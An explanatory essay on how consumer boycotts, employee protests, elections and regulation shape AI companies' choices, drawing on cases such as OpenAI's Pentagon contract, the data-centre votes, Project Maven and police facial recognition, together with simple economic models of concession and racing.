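# How public demand and political incentives shape the behaviour of AI companies

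## What does it mean to say that citizens are part of AI companies' incentives?

A company's incentives are the rewards and penalties it expects from the choices open to it. People usually describe the incentives of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in terms of money and rivalry. On this account, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others need revenue and investors, each fears falling behind the rest, and the public is a bystander. Ramos gives a version of this account in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*. She writes that competition among the leading American companies, and with Chinese ones, shapes their business models, and that governments hesitate to impose rules that might drive the companies away.

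In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*, a majority of Americans say they have little or no control over the use of AI in their lives. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a junior-high science teacher in Utah said that federal policy amounted to letting the companies "do whatever they want".

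This picture is incomplete because the onlookers are also voters and the companies' customers, staff and neighbours. What they buy, tolerate, vote for and complain about affects what is profitable for the companies. Ramos qualifies the picture herself near the end of her essay, writing that governments and consumers "still have leverage".

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that citizens are part of AI companies' incentives has three versions, and people often switch between them. The descriptive version is that public reactions affect what AI companies choose to do. The strategic version is that citizens can produce such effects deliberately. The moral version is that citizens therefore share responsibility for how AI turns out.

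The descriptive version is the easiest to accept, even for people who regret the public's mood. Fortune (2026) reported in August on a critic of Anthropic who blamed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for feeding the public's negative view of AI, and who worried that this view was making business difficult. The complaint assumes that public opinion of AI companies can hurt their business. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a longer cycle in which advocates promote a technology, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention and officials respond with rules. Its examples are cars, television and the internet. The commentary does not test this pattern, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

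The strategic version also requires that people can deliberately influence public reactions. If those reactions only followed accidents and headlines that nobody controls, they could move companies but would be useless as a tool. The political economist David Baron, who studies conflicts between activists and firms, thinks a full count would probably show that most boycotts fail. But in *Going Head to Head*, Baron (2003) warns against judging pressure by that count. A US president vetoes few bills, partly because Congress writes bills with the veto in mind, and many firms likewise change their policies early to avoid becoming targets. If that is right, the public sometimes influences firms without a visible campaign, which makes its influence hard to measure and easy to exaggerate.

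As for the moral version, it needs premises that the other two do not supply, above all about what one person's choice contributes.

### An invitation from inside the industry

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for the strategic version at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. The published text, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), starts from the claim that companies grow AI systems more than they design them, and do not fully understand the result. Clark expects the systems to become far more capable. He says that elites have so far discussed what to do about this among themselves, and that they should spend less time explaining the technology and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He adds that a wider conversation could also lead to much more drastic policy, because "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for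 more ambitious things".

Clark then tells people what to demand. Those worried about employment should "force us to share economic data". Those worried about mental health and child safety should force the companies to monitor their platforms for harm and share what they find. Those worried about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, should force the companies to publish details. Clark expects "some crisis" and wants a transparency regime in place beforehand.

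Clark does not explain why a company willing to publish such things would need to be forced. The most likely reason is competition. A company that discloses its problems alone is the only one embarrassed, while a demand on the whole industry would also apply to its rivals.

A less flattering answer is that a company that invites pressure can choose a kind it finds acceptable. Clark's requests all concern information, and none would stop a model's release, slow its development or make Anthropic pay for harm. The Decoder reported that Clark also described the goal as encouraging responsible innovation while avoiding the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that nuclear power faced. Disclosure now would then be partly a way to reduce the risk of harsher regulation later. OpenAI also asks for rules that suit it. Its public policy agenda supports a federal framework under which the government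 would evaluate the most capable models and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made a different accusation. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks responded to a post by Clark by accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Fortune later explained that he meant the company uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, and so gets rid of startups and open-source competitors. Sacks thinks the rules are too strict for everyone else, whereas the worry about Clark's list is that it is too lenient on Anthropic. Both could be true of the same rule, since a reporting duty may be easy to meet for a company with a large safety staff but hard for a small one. Clark called the accusation "perplexing". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic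 reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also doubted it, calling the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic a convenient line for people who want AI to move faster.

The best reply to the objection is that a company can invite pressure that it cannot control, whether or not Clark is sincere. Baron gives the example of the oil company BP, whose chief executive declared in 1997 that it was time to take climate policy seriously and announced a 10% cut in the company's carbon dioxide emissions. When BP later sought permission to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, campaigners used its green reputation against it. A Greenpeace campaigner said that BP's branding had given them the impetus to make the company "fulfill the implicit promises they've made". A shareholder resolution to phase out oil and gas won only 7% of the vote, but in November 2002 BP left the lobby group leading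 the campaign to open the refuge. This was a real but narrow concession, since BP went on producing oil.

Something similar may be happening in AI. California adopted its Transparency in Frontier AI Act just before Clark spoke, so his speech did not cause it, but the Act requires part of what he asked for by making developers disclose how they manage risk. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI published a risk framework in response. A company cannot withdraw from a legal duty when it becomes awkward, and outsiders can use what the company discloses to ask for more. The public has also made demands that Clark did not mention. In November 2026, American voters pressed hardest on data centres and electricity bills. The objection is a good reason to distrust any company's account of what the public should demand from it, but a much weaker reason to think that the demands are harmless.

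### Exit and voice, private and public politics

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways people can press a company or other organisation that has let them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in order to change it, which he called voice. Managers who see only departures know that something is wrong but have to guess what. People who complain tell managers the reason, but managers can ignore them more easily if they have nowhere else to go.

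OpenAI faced both incentives within a few days in early 2026. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later, on 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified network.

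Some users left ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Its US uninstalls rose by 295% on 28 February, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, took first place in Apple's App Store. Neither figure shows what share of ChatGPT's users left, and the boycott does not explain all of Claude's rise. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and had been in the top ten since.

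OpenAI's employees voiced their objections. Many signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a research scientist posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

Baron distinguishes private politics, in which people press a company directly, from public politics, in which they act through elections, legislation, regulators and courts. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) defines the field as conflict, and its resolution, "without reliance on the law or government". His standard example is Greenpeace's 2000 campaign against Coca-Cola, whose vending machines used refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Instead of lobbying for a ban, Greenpeace produced a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap and asked the public to stick it on the machines. Coca-Cola agreed to phase the gases out by the 2004 Olympics.

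The revolt over the Pentagon contract was private politics, even though the contract was with a government, because users and staff directed their pressure at OpenAI. Baron recommends that activists target consumer products that people can easily swap for another, and chatbots fit that description. He considers companies that sell to other businesses less vulnerable, which matters for AI companies with large corporate sales.

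In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts by 79% to 21%, after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus there. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, counted about 28 successful measures against data centres nationwide by the next morning. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, used later results and found that opponents had won 40 of 41 votes.

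Boycotts and government regulation affect each other. In the economic model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, firms without an active regulator regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. The possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delay.

### The feedback loop

These pieces form a loop. A company acts and people react. Some of them, or officials who answer to them, then respond in a way that hurts or benefits the company. This changes what the company can expect from its options, so it chooses its next act accordingly, and people react again.

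Much public feeling never gets from reaction to response. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that opinion has no effect on a company until somebody cancels, resigns, votes or legislates because of it. Approval also feeds the loop, with much less effort, when a company builds what its users rate highly. In the newsletter that carried his speech, Clark summarised experiments by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which participants rated flattering AI answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not flatter them.

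OpenAI's Pentagon contract shows a company responding to public pressure within four days. OpenAI announced the deal on a Friday. Over the weekend, users left and staff objected in public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775% in a day. OpenAI had apparently not expected to lose customers and goodwill over the contract. On Monday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published, rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers.

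The timing of the amendment and Altman's apology make it hard to believe that the amendment was only a clarification, though he had claimed over the weekend that the original deal already prohibited mass surveillance. But the change was partial. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the wording a significant improvement regarding surveillance but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons. Other legal experts doubted that anyone could enforce the new wording.

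The data centre case took longer, and its causes and effects are harder to separate. Companies proposed large sites, and residents objected, mostly over electricity prices. Officials began to act before the election. In August the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for data centres. Local votes followed, and after Hubbard, Ohio, voted for a ban, its mayor said that a proposed 300-megawatt project was dead. Gioino describes the industry as losing its "social license", a mining term for a community's continuing consent, without which permits stall and lawsuits pile up.

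Two days after the election, OpenAI issued a "National Community Compact" in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. It promised to pay for the electricity and grid infrastructure of the campuses it owns and operates, and to post financial guarantees so that other customers would not have to pay for cancelled projects. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters had just backed a demand for financial guarantees from large developers seeking tax breaks. OpenAI told Gioino that the compact had been months in the making and put in writing what the company was already doing. If so, the votes did not cause the compact, but OpenAI's anticipation of them might have, since public anger had been plain since the summer. That would be an example of Baron's veto.

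### How companies act on the public

Companies also try to shape the public reactions that will later affect them, and they can do so at nearly every step of this feedback loop.

AI companies can change how people see the product. On the day of the compact, OpenAI began to call its data centres "compute campuses". "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse," a brand strategist told Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*. According to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* (2026), Altman said that Silicon Valley's pitch for AI had missed the mark. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements also influenced how people saw the product, by showing Claude to many of them before any boycott began.

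Marketing also reaches government officials. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Anthropic had helped cause its quarrel with the Pentagon through years of "ridiculous hype" about what the technology could do. By her account, the company had to refuse demand that it had helped create.

Companies also try to draft the policy response before anyone else does. Alongside the compact, OpenAI released a blueprint for data-centre rules that would apply to other developers too. The day before, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had published an essay that predicted AI would be the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election and advised candidates to help people use AI instead of "shielding them" from it. In *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*, Gil (2026) reads the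 essay as a case for letting development continue at full speed. Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, intervened more directly by spending hundreds of millions of dollars to help elect Republicans. They lost both houses of Congress, and in Texas, where Musk backed candidates, voters elected a governor who had called for a pause on data centres.

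## How does outside pressure enter an AI company's decisions?

Companies would not spend money on shaping the public's reactions unless they expected those reactions to cost them something. A simple rule shows how that cost enters a decision. Suppose that critics demand a change, and the company can either make it or refuse. If it cares only about profit, it concedes when

C < R + pK + S

- C is the cost of conceding: the profit the company gives up by making the change, plus the cost of any further demands that its surrender encourages.
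- R is lost revenue: what departing customers would have brought in, after costs, for as long as they stay away.
- p is the added probability of regulation if the company refuses, and K is what that regulation would cost. Refused building permits belong here too.
- S is the cost of losing staff and investors: finding replacements, delayed work, and dearer capital.

Real companies have motives besides profit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also treat AI companies as if they wanted only profit. They call this a kind of worst case, because most other motives favour responsible conduct, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

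### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI company has a contract to analyse camera footage for a police force, worth $60 million in profit over the next year, and critics want it to cancel. It also has 4 million individual subscribers, who each bring in $20 a month after costs. The company expects 5% of them to leave for a year if it keeps the contract, which would cost it $48 million. It thinks that keeping the contract would also raise the chance of a new law by five percentage points, and that the law would cost it $300 million, so the expected cost is $15 million. It estimates that losing staff and investors would cost another $10 million. These costs total $73 million, which is more than the contract's profit, so the company cancels it.

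The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Assumption changed | R | pK | S | Loss from refusing | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 15 | 10 | 73 | 60 | Concede |
| Customers stay away for a week | 0.9 | 15 | 10 | 25.9 | 60 | Refuse |
| Businesses provide four-fifths of subscription profit | 9.6 | 15 | 10 | 34.6 | 60 | Refuse |
| Customers who leave join a rival | 72 | 15 | 10 | 97 | 60 | Concede |
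| A rival takes over the cancelled contract | 48 | 15 | 10 | 73 | 85 | Refuse |

The boycott's duration matters most. With everything else unchanged, it has to last nearly nine months before conceding is worthwhile. But the company has to decide in the first days, when it cannot know how many customers will come back, so it may concede to a boycott that would have collapsed anyway. OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract in 2026 during this early period of uncertainty. A one-week boycott could also succeed by making the company fear a political response, but in this example it would have to raise the chance of the new law by more than 16 percentage points instead of five.

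The third row assumes that business customers stay. They often have long contracts and software built around one supplier, and they may not care about the police contract. The company in this row has only 800,000 individual subscribers, so losing 5% of them hardly matters. Campaigners who face such a company would do better to find a few large clients with reputations to protect.

In the fourth row, each lost subscriber costs the company an extra $120, because the money helps a rival build its next model. Subscribers who leave a chatbot probably do usually switch to a rival, since many people find it hard to give up AI. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI, even against her ethics, to stay competitive in the job market. Someone in that position can punish one company only by paying another, which increases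 the pressure on the company they leave. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how the other company behaves.

In the last row, competition works against the critics. A rival would take the police contract if the company gave it up, so conceding would cost the company the profit plus an assumed $25 million from strengthening a competitor. The company therefore refuses, although its customers are as angry as before. Even if it had conceded, the rival would have analysed the footage for the police.

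### When rivals are racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme form of competition, in which the first team to build a powerful AI takes the prize. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

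A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

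In the model, when two teams have full enmity and μ (the importance of skill relative to skimping on precautions) is 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams at half the enmity, it is zero. Risk also falls as μ rises, because a team gains less from skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. This complicates demands for transparency, because news of how capable a rival has become may speed up a race. Askell and colleagues favour openness because news of a rival's precautions could slow a race by showing that nobody is cutting corners, though they do not want everything published.

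The model contains no customers or regulators, but a penalty can represent their pressure. The figures below come from adding this penalty, which is not in the original paper. Suppose the winner of the two-team race incurs a penalty of 0.5 × (1 − s), where s is its level of safety. If the penalty applies to both teams, they raise their safety from 0.5 to about 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. If it applies to only one, that team chooses about 0.78, and its rival rises to about 0.67 because it can keep up while giving up less safety. The chance of disaster is then 28%, so pressure on one company helps considerably even without pressure on the other.

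That result depends on a rival that fears disaster and adjusts. Suppose instead that the rival always chooses 0.2, perhaps because it thinks the danger isn't real. Without a penalty, the chance of disaster is 74%. Penalising the more careful team lowers it only to 73%, because that team takes more precautions but wins 17% of races instead of 32%. A penalty harsh enough to make the careful team take every precaution raises the chance of disaster to 78%, because the careless rival almost always wins.

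Askell and colleagues point out that AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies entering a market late often do better than pioneers. They therefore present their own analysis as a pessimistic case. Where companies release one model after another, customers and officials can also punish the same company more than once, which they cannot do in a race that ends with the first winner.

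### Markets, courts and regulators

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, describe three outside incentives for responsible development. Customers pay more for safe products and avoid companies with bad reputations. Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Regulation forbids some risky conduct and makes the rest more expensive. They use these incentives to explain why drug companies, which, like AI companies, gain from being first, do not compete by abandoning safety. Together, these pressures have raised the minimum level of safety that companies in older industries must meet.

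They then describe AI safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the others. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each company gets 1 more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both are careless and end up with 1 instead of 3. If carelessness carries a penalty of 2, each company instead gets 1 more by being careful, whatever the other does. But if only one company faces the penalty, it will be careful and get 0, while its rival is careless and gets 4.

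Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, arguing that the technology could violate privacy and suppress political speech. Askell and colleagues explain that a company that builds safeguards against such misuse bears their cost, and may gain little if neither courts nor regulators punish companies that do without them. Such a company therefore has a reason to want the same rule to apply to everyone. The call for a law was also convenient for Microsoft, but that does not make the reasoning wrong.

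The paper lists five things that make companies more likely to cooperate: trusting the others to cooperate, expecting to gain more if everyone is careful, losing less if they are the only careful one, gaining less by cheating on careful rivals, and fearing the result if everyone is careless. Public pressure acts most directly on the gains from cheating. It can also protect a company that is the only careful one, if customers reward it. But pressure aimed at a company's reputation can make cooperation less likely, by making rivals look less trustworthy to each other than they are.

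The authors think all three outside incentives are weaker for AI than for established products. Some harms, such as lost trust in what people read online, are too diffuse for a court to attribute to one company. Others might be larger than any company could pay for, and because a company can lose no more than it has, it may give too little weight to the worst cases. Regulators struggle to measure the risks, and companies can move to another country. The authors also wrote that few laws were aimed at AI, which is less true now that California requires developers to disclose how they manage risk.

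Companies can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. If that is the reason, p in the decision rule matters even where no new law passes, because companies keep their promises better when a regulator can penalise them.

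### Why hidden risks are hard to punish

Customers can respond only to what they know about. Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge an important quality of it even after using it. In car repair, the usual example, the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. The safety of an AI model is similarly hard to judge. A user soon finds out whether a chatbot is quick and helpful, but a year of harmless conversations is poor evidence of whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power grid. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect either.

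The economist George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* showed what can happen to a market when sellers know more than buyers about quality. His example was used cars, of which the bad ones are called lemons. Buyers cannot tell which cars are bad, so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average quality and then the price.

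In a hypothetical market, a carefully built AI service costs $26 a month to provide and is worth $30 to its users, while a careless one costs $17 and is worth $20. Users cannot tell them apart and think each is equally likely, so they will pay at most $25 for either. The careful company loses at least $1 a month on every customer. It has to leave the market or become careless, and once users realise this, they will pay only $20. Nobody can then buy the careful service, even though users would have paid more for it than it costs to provide.

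AI differs from Akerlof's cars in two ways that make the problem worse. First, a car's owner knows whether it is a lemon, but an AI developer may not know how dangerous its own model is. Askell and colleagues think that an overconfident company could invest too little in safety without meaning to. So making companies reveal what they know will not be enough if they have not done the research. Second, many of the people at risk are not customers, so a buyer who understood a model's risks perfectly might still choose it if those risks fell on somebody else.

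A company is much easier to punish for a contract or an advertisement. Everyone sees it at once, it has one company's name on it, and the company can undo it. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes a 2001 Toyota advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth. Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott over racial stereotyping. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%.

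Customers cannot easily tell when an AI company has skipped a safety test, so a company trying to please them may spend too much on what they notice and too little on the rest. Customers could punish the company after something goes wrong, but Askell and colleagues object that this leaves everyone exposed in the meantime, and that some failures may be irreversible. Independent tests and published incident reports could correct some of this imbalance by giving people information they can act on before the harm is done.

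### Which companies give in

Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, has done much of the research on what makes companies concede. His 2008 study covered boycotts of large listed companies that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53 (37%) gave in, according to a summary from Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Brayden King* gives the figure from the same study as 25%. A later paper by King cites the 2008 study, among others, for the estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. Even the lower figure is too high for boycotts in general, because the study leaves out campaigns that no major newspaper noticed.

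Companies were most likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined. A previous fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. That is plausible, but the sales result is weaker support than it seems, because it concerns sales declines before the boycott and does not measure how many customers the boycott drove away.

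The finding suggests that R in the decision rule, or at least its value in the first weeks, is not what worries managers most. A damaged reputation affects every term on that side of the rule because it influences future customers, officials deciding whom to regulate, and people deciding where to work or invest. This would explain why a company might give in to a boycott that had barely reduced its sales.

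Share prices give a rough measure of how seriously investors take boycott threats. King's 2011 study followed 133 boycotts of 177 companies, whose share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and, if the boycott went on, by 0.7% for each day of national coverage (Kellogg School, *Boycotts and the bottom line*, 2011). For a company worth $500 billion, half a per cent is $2.5 billion, far more than most boycotts could cost it in sales. Baron had earlier called the evidence on boycotts and share prices largely inconclusive (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2003).

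King and the sociologist Sarah Soule had also studied 342 protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price with what investors would have expected given the wider market. From 20 days before a protest to five days after it, prices fell about 1% short of that expectation, but only 0.4% short when they left out protests that coincided with other important company news. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because most of this period came before the protest. Over just the day of the protest and the day before, the shortfall was about 0.3%.

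The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. Returns were about four percentage points lower than they otherwise would have been when protesters raised labour issues, and five to six points lower when they raised consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott had a detectable effect. Returns fell less for companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily, probably because investors had little left to learn about them.

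These studies concern listed companies in the newspaper era, so they apply only partly to AI. Google's and Meta's share prices react within minutes. The specialist laboratories had not yet gone public in April 2026, when Axios reported that consumers' growing distrust did not seem to be changing how AI chief executives talked. Axios suggested that the executives might regret this once their companies went public and had to show shareholders rising revenue every quarter. Until then, private investors can still offer less money or ask for better terms, but outsiders cannot see this happen, so campaigners cannot point to it.

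Politicians also react to boycotts. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarises research in which boycotts led politicians to return a larger share of the targeted companies' campaign contributions. A company that politicians avoid will find it harder to stop a law it dislikes, so a boycott can raise p even if its organisers never mention regulation. Disputes over land and electricity can have the same effect. Axios cites a count of 48 data-centre projects, worth more than $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. An AI company can't make up for a refused site by winning back subscribers.

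King's advice to companies has changed. In 2011 he told those with excellent reputations to concede early, before coverage built up. Boycotts of the most admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies. Later, when activists across the political spectrum were calling boycotts, he told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to "wait it out". If managers follow that advice, they will take a boycott seriously only if it looks likely to last.

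King has also found that companies known for social responsibility are more likely to be targeted by boycotts, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. In AI, this would put a company that has advertised its concern for safety at greater risk, while a less careful rival with no such reputation might escape attention. Campaigners would then penalise the more careful company, which would reduce the danger very little unless they also won a rule that binds the careless one.

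## What have customers and employees got technology companies to change?

In 2018 Google's employees got the company to give up a military contract. Two years later IBM, Amazon and Microsoft declined to supply facial recognition to American police, and in 2026 OpenAI rewrote part of its Pentagon contract while users were deleting ChatGPT. Campaigners count all three as victories, but some companies conceded much more than others, and some later reversed their concessions.

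### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, a programme to develop software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. The military had far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied image-recognition software, which it said only flagged images for people to review.

The press revealed Google's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

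This was less than the staff had asked for. Google let the contract run until it expired in 2019, and the principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. Google also told staff that year that the company taking over the project would use Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of the work.

There is unusually direct evidence that the protest caused the decision. Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was also small, which made it easier to give up. Executives put it at $9 million, although staff had suggested in internal emails that it could grow to $250 million a year, so Google gave up more in possible future business than in current profit.

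Google's withdrawal that October from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, is weak evidence of what the staff achieved. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. It might well have lost the bid, so it gave up little by withdrawing, despite the contract's size.

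Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes the success of such protests to AI researchers' shared culture and their scarcity. They went to the same few conferences, published in the same places and largely agreed about what responsible work looked like, so they could organise quickly. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in 2018, and a company that lost them could not easily replace them or carry on with a skeleton staff. Belfield adds that managers and the Pentagon seem to have thought that only they had to agree, and were unprepared for employees who could refuse.

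Customers mattered indirectly. Google depends on the public using its services, and its staff were good at getting press attention, so a dispute inside the company could cause problems with its users. Palantir faced less of this risk because it sells data-analysis software mostly to large clients. Under the decision rule, Google's staff threatened R as well as S.

Another Google protest fits the scarcity explanation. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Forced arbitration had kept workers' complaints out of court. The walkout helped end it for full-time workers but not for contractors, who were presumably easier to replace.

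Scarcity can't be the whole explanation. In the summer of 2018, employees of several technology companies wrote open letters against contracts with US immigration agencies. Their skills were also in demand, yet Belfield does not count those letters among the clear successes. He chose his examples to illustrate a pattern and did not compare a full set of successful and failed protests, so his examples can't show how often scarce workers succeed.

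Some Google employees doubted that protest could be a lasting safeguard. Two months after Google published the principles, the press revealed Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Two employees who circulated a letter against it complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", because workers had to discover and fight each project separately.

Google gradually weakened its Maven concession. In December 2022 it won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed from its principles the whole list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the revision by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. In 2019 Hassabis had advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet"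 if they disliked what a company was doing.

The weapons pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google had written it alone and could delete it without anyone's consent. Google's staff kept the company out of this military work for years, but other companies supplied the software. Palantir became a leading Maven contractor, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on one of Palantir's Maven contracts to almost $1.3 billion.

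### Police use of facial recognition

Police forces use facial recognition to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database, often of mugshots. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and returns those that score above a threshold. Critics wanted companies to stop selling the software to the police, partly because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person and partly because an accurate system would make it easier to track anyone.

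Researchers applied the first pressure. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could identify the gender of 1,270 members of parliament from their photographs. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but IBM's misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Police were interested in a different task, but the result suggested that companies had not checked their products on all groups of people.

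The companies responded by improving the software. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to 1.5%, and IBM's had halved to 17%. Amazon's, which the first study had not measured, was about 31%. The independent test had exposed a fault and given the companies it named a strong reason to fix it, which they could do without leaving the police market.

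Amazon resisted pressure to restrict its sales of facial recognition the longest. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, to compare members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the group had used the default threshold of 80%, although it advised police to use a much higher one. Employees also wrote to the company that summer, asking it to stop selling the software to the police. Amazon continued its sales after a 2019 shareholder proposal to ban sales to governments won only 2.4% of votes.

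On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. Social scientists call events like this trigger events because they suddenly raise attention to an issue and make action easier to win. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition's facial recognition. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

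Given the timing, the protests very likely prompted the announcements. Research and staff letters had not achieved this in the previous two years, but they gave executives who wanted to respond to the protests in June 2020 a specific product to withdraw and a well-known reason to withdraw it. IBM's announcement probably also put pressure on the other two companies, since each company that stopped selling made those still selling more conspicuous.

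But the three companies gave up very little. Facial recognition was a small business for IBM. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to US police departments. Amazon did have police customers, but the Washington Post had reported in 2019 that one of the best known, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches. When a company loses so little by conceding, slight pressure is enough to make it worthwhile, and the company may come out ahead from the favourable coverage alone.

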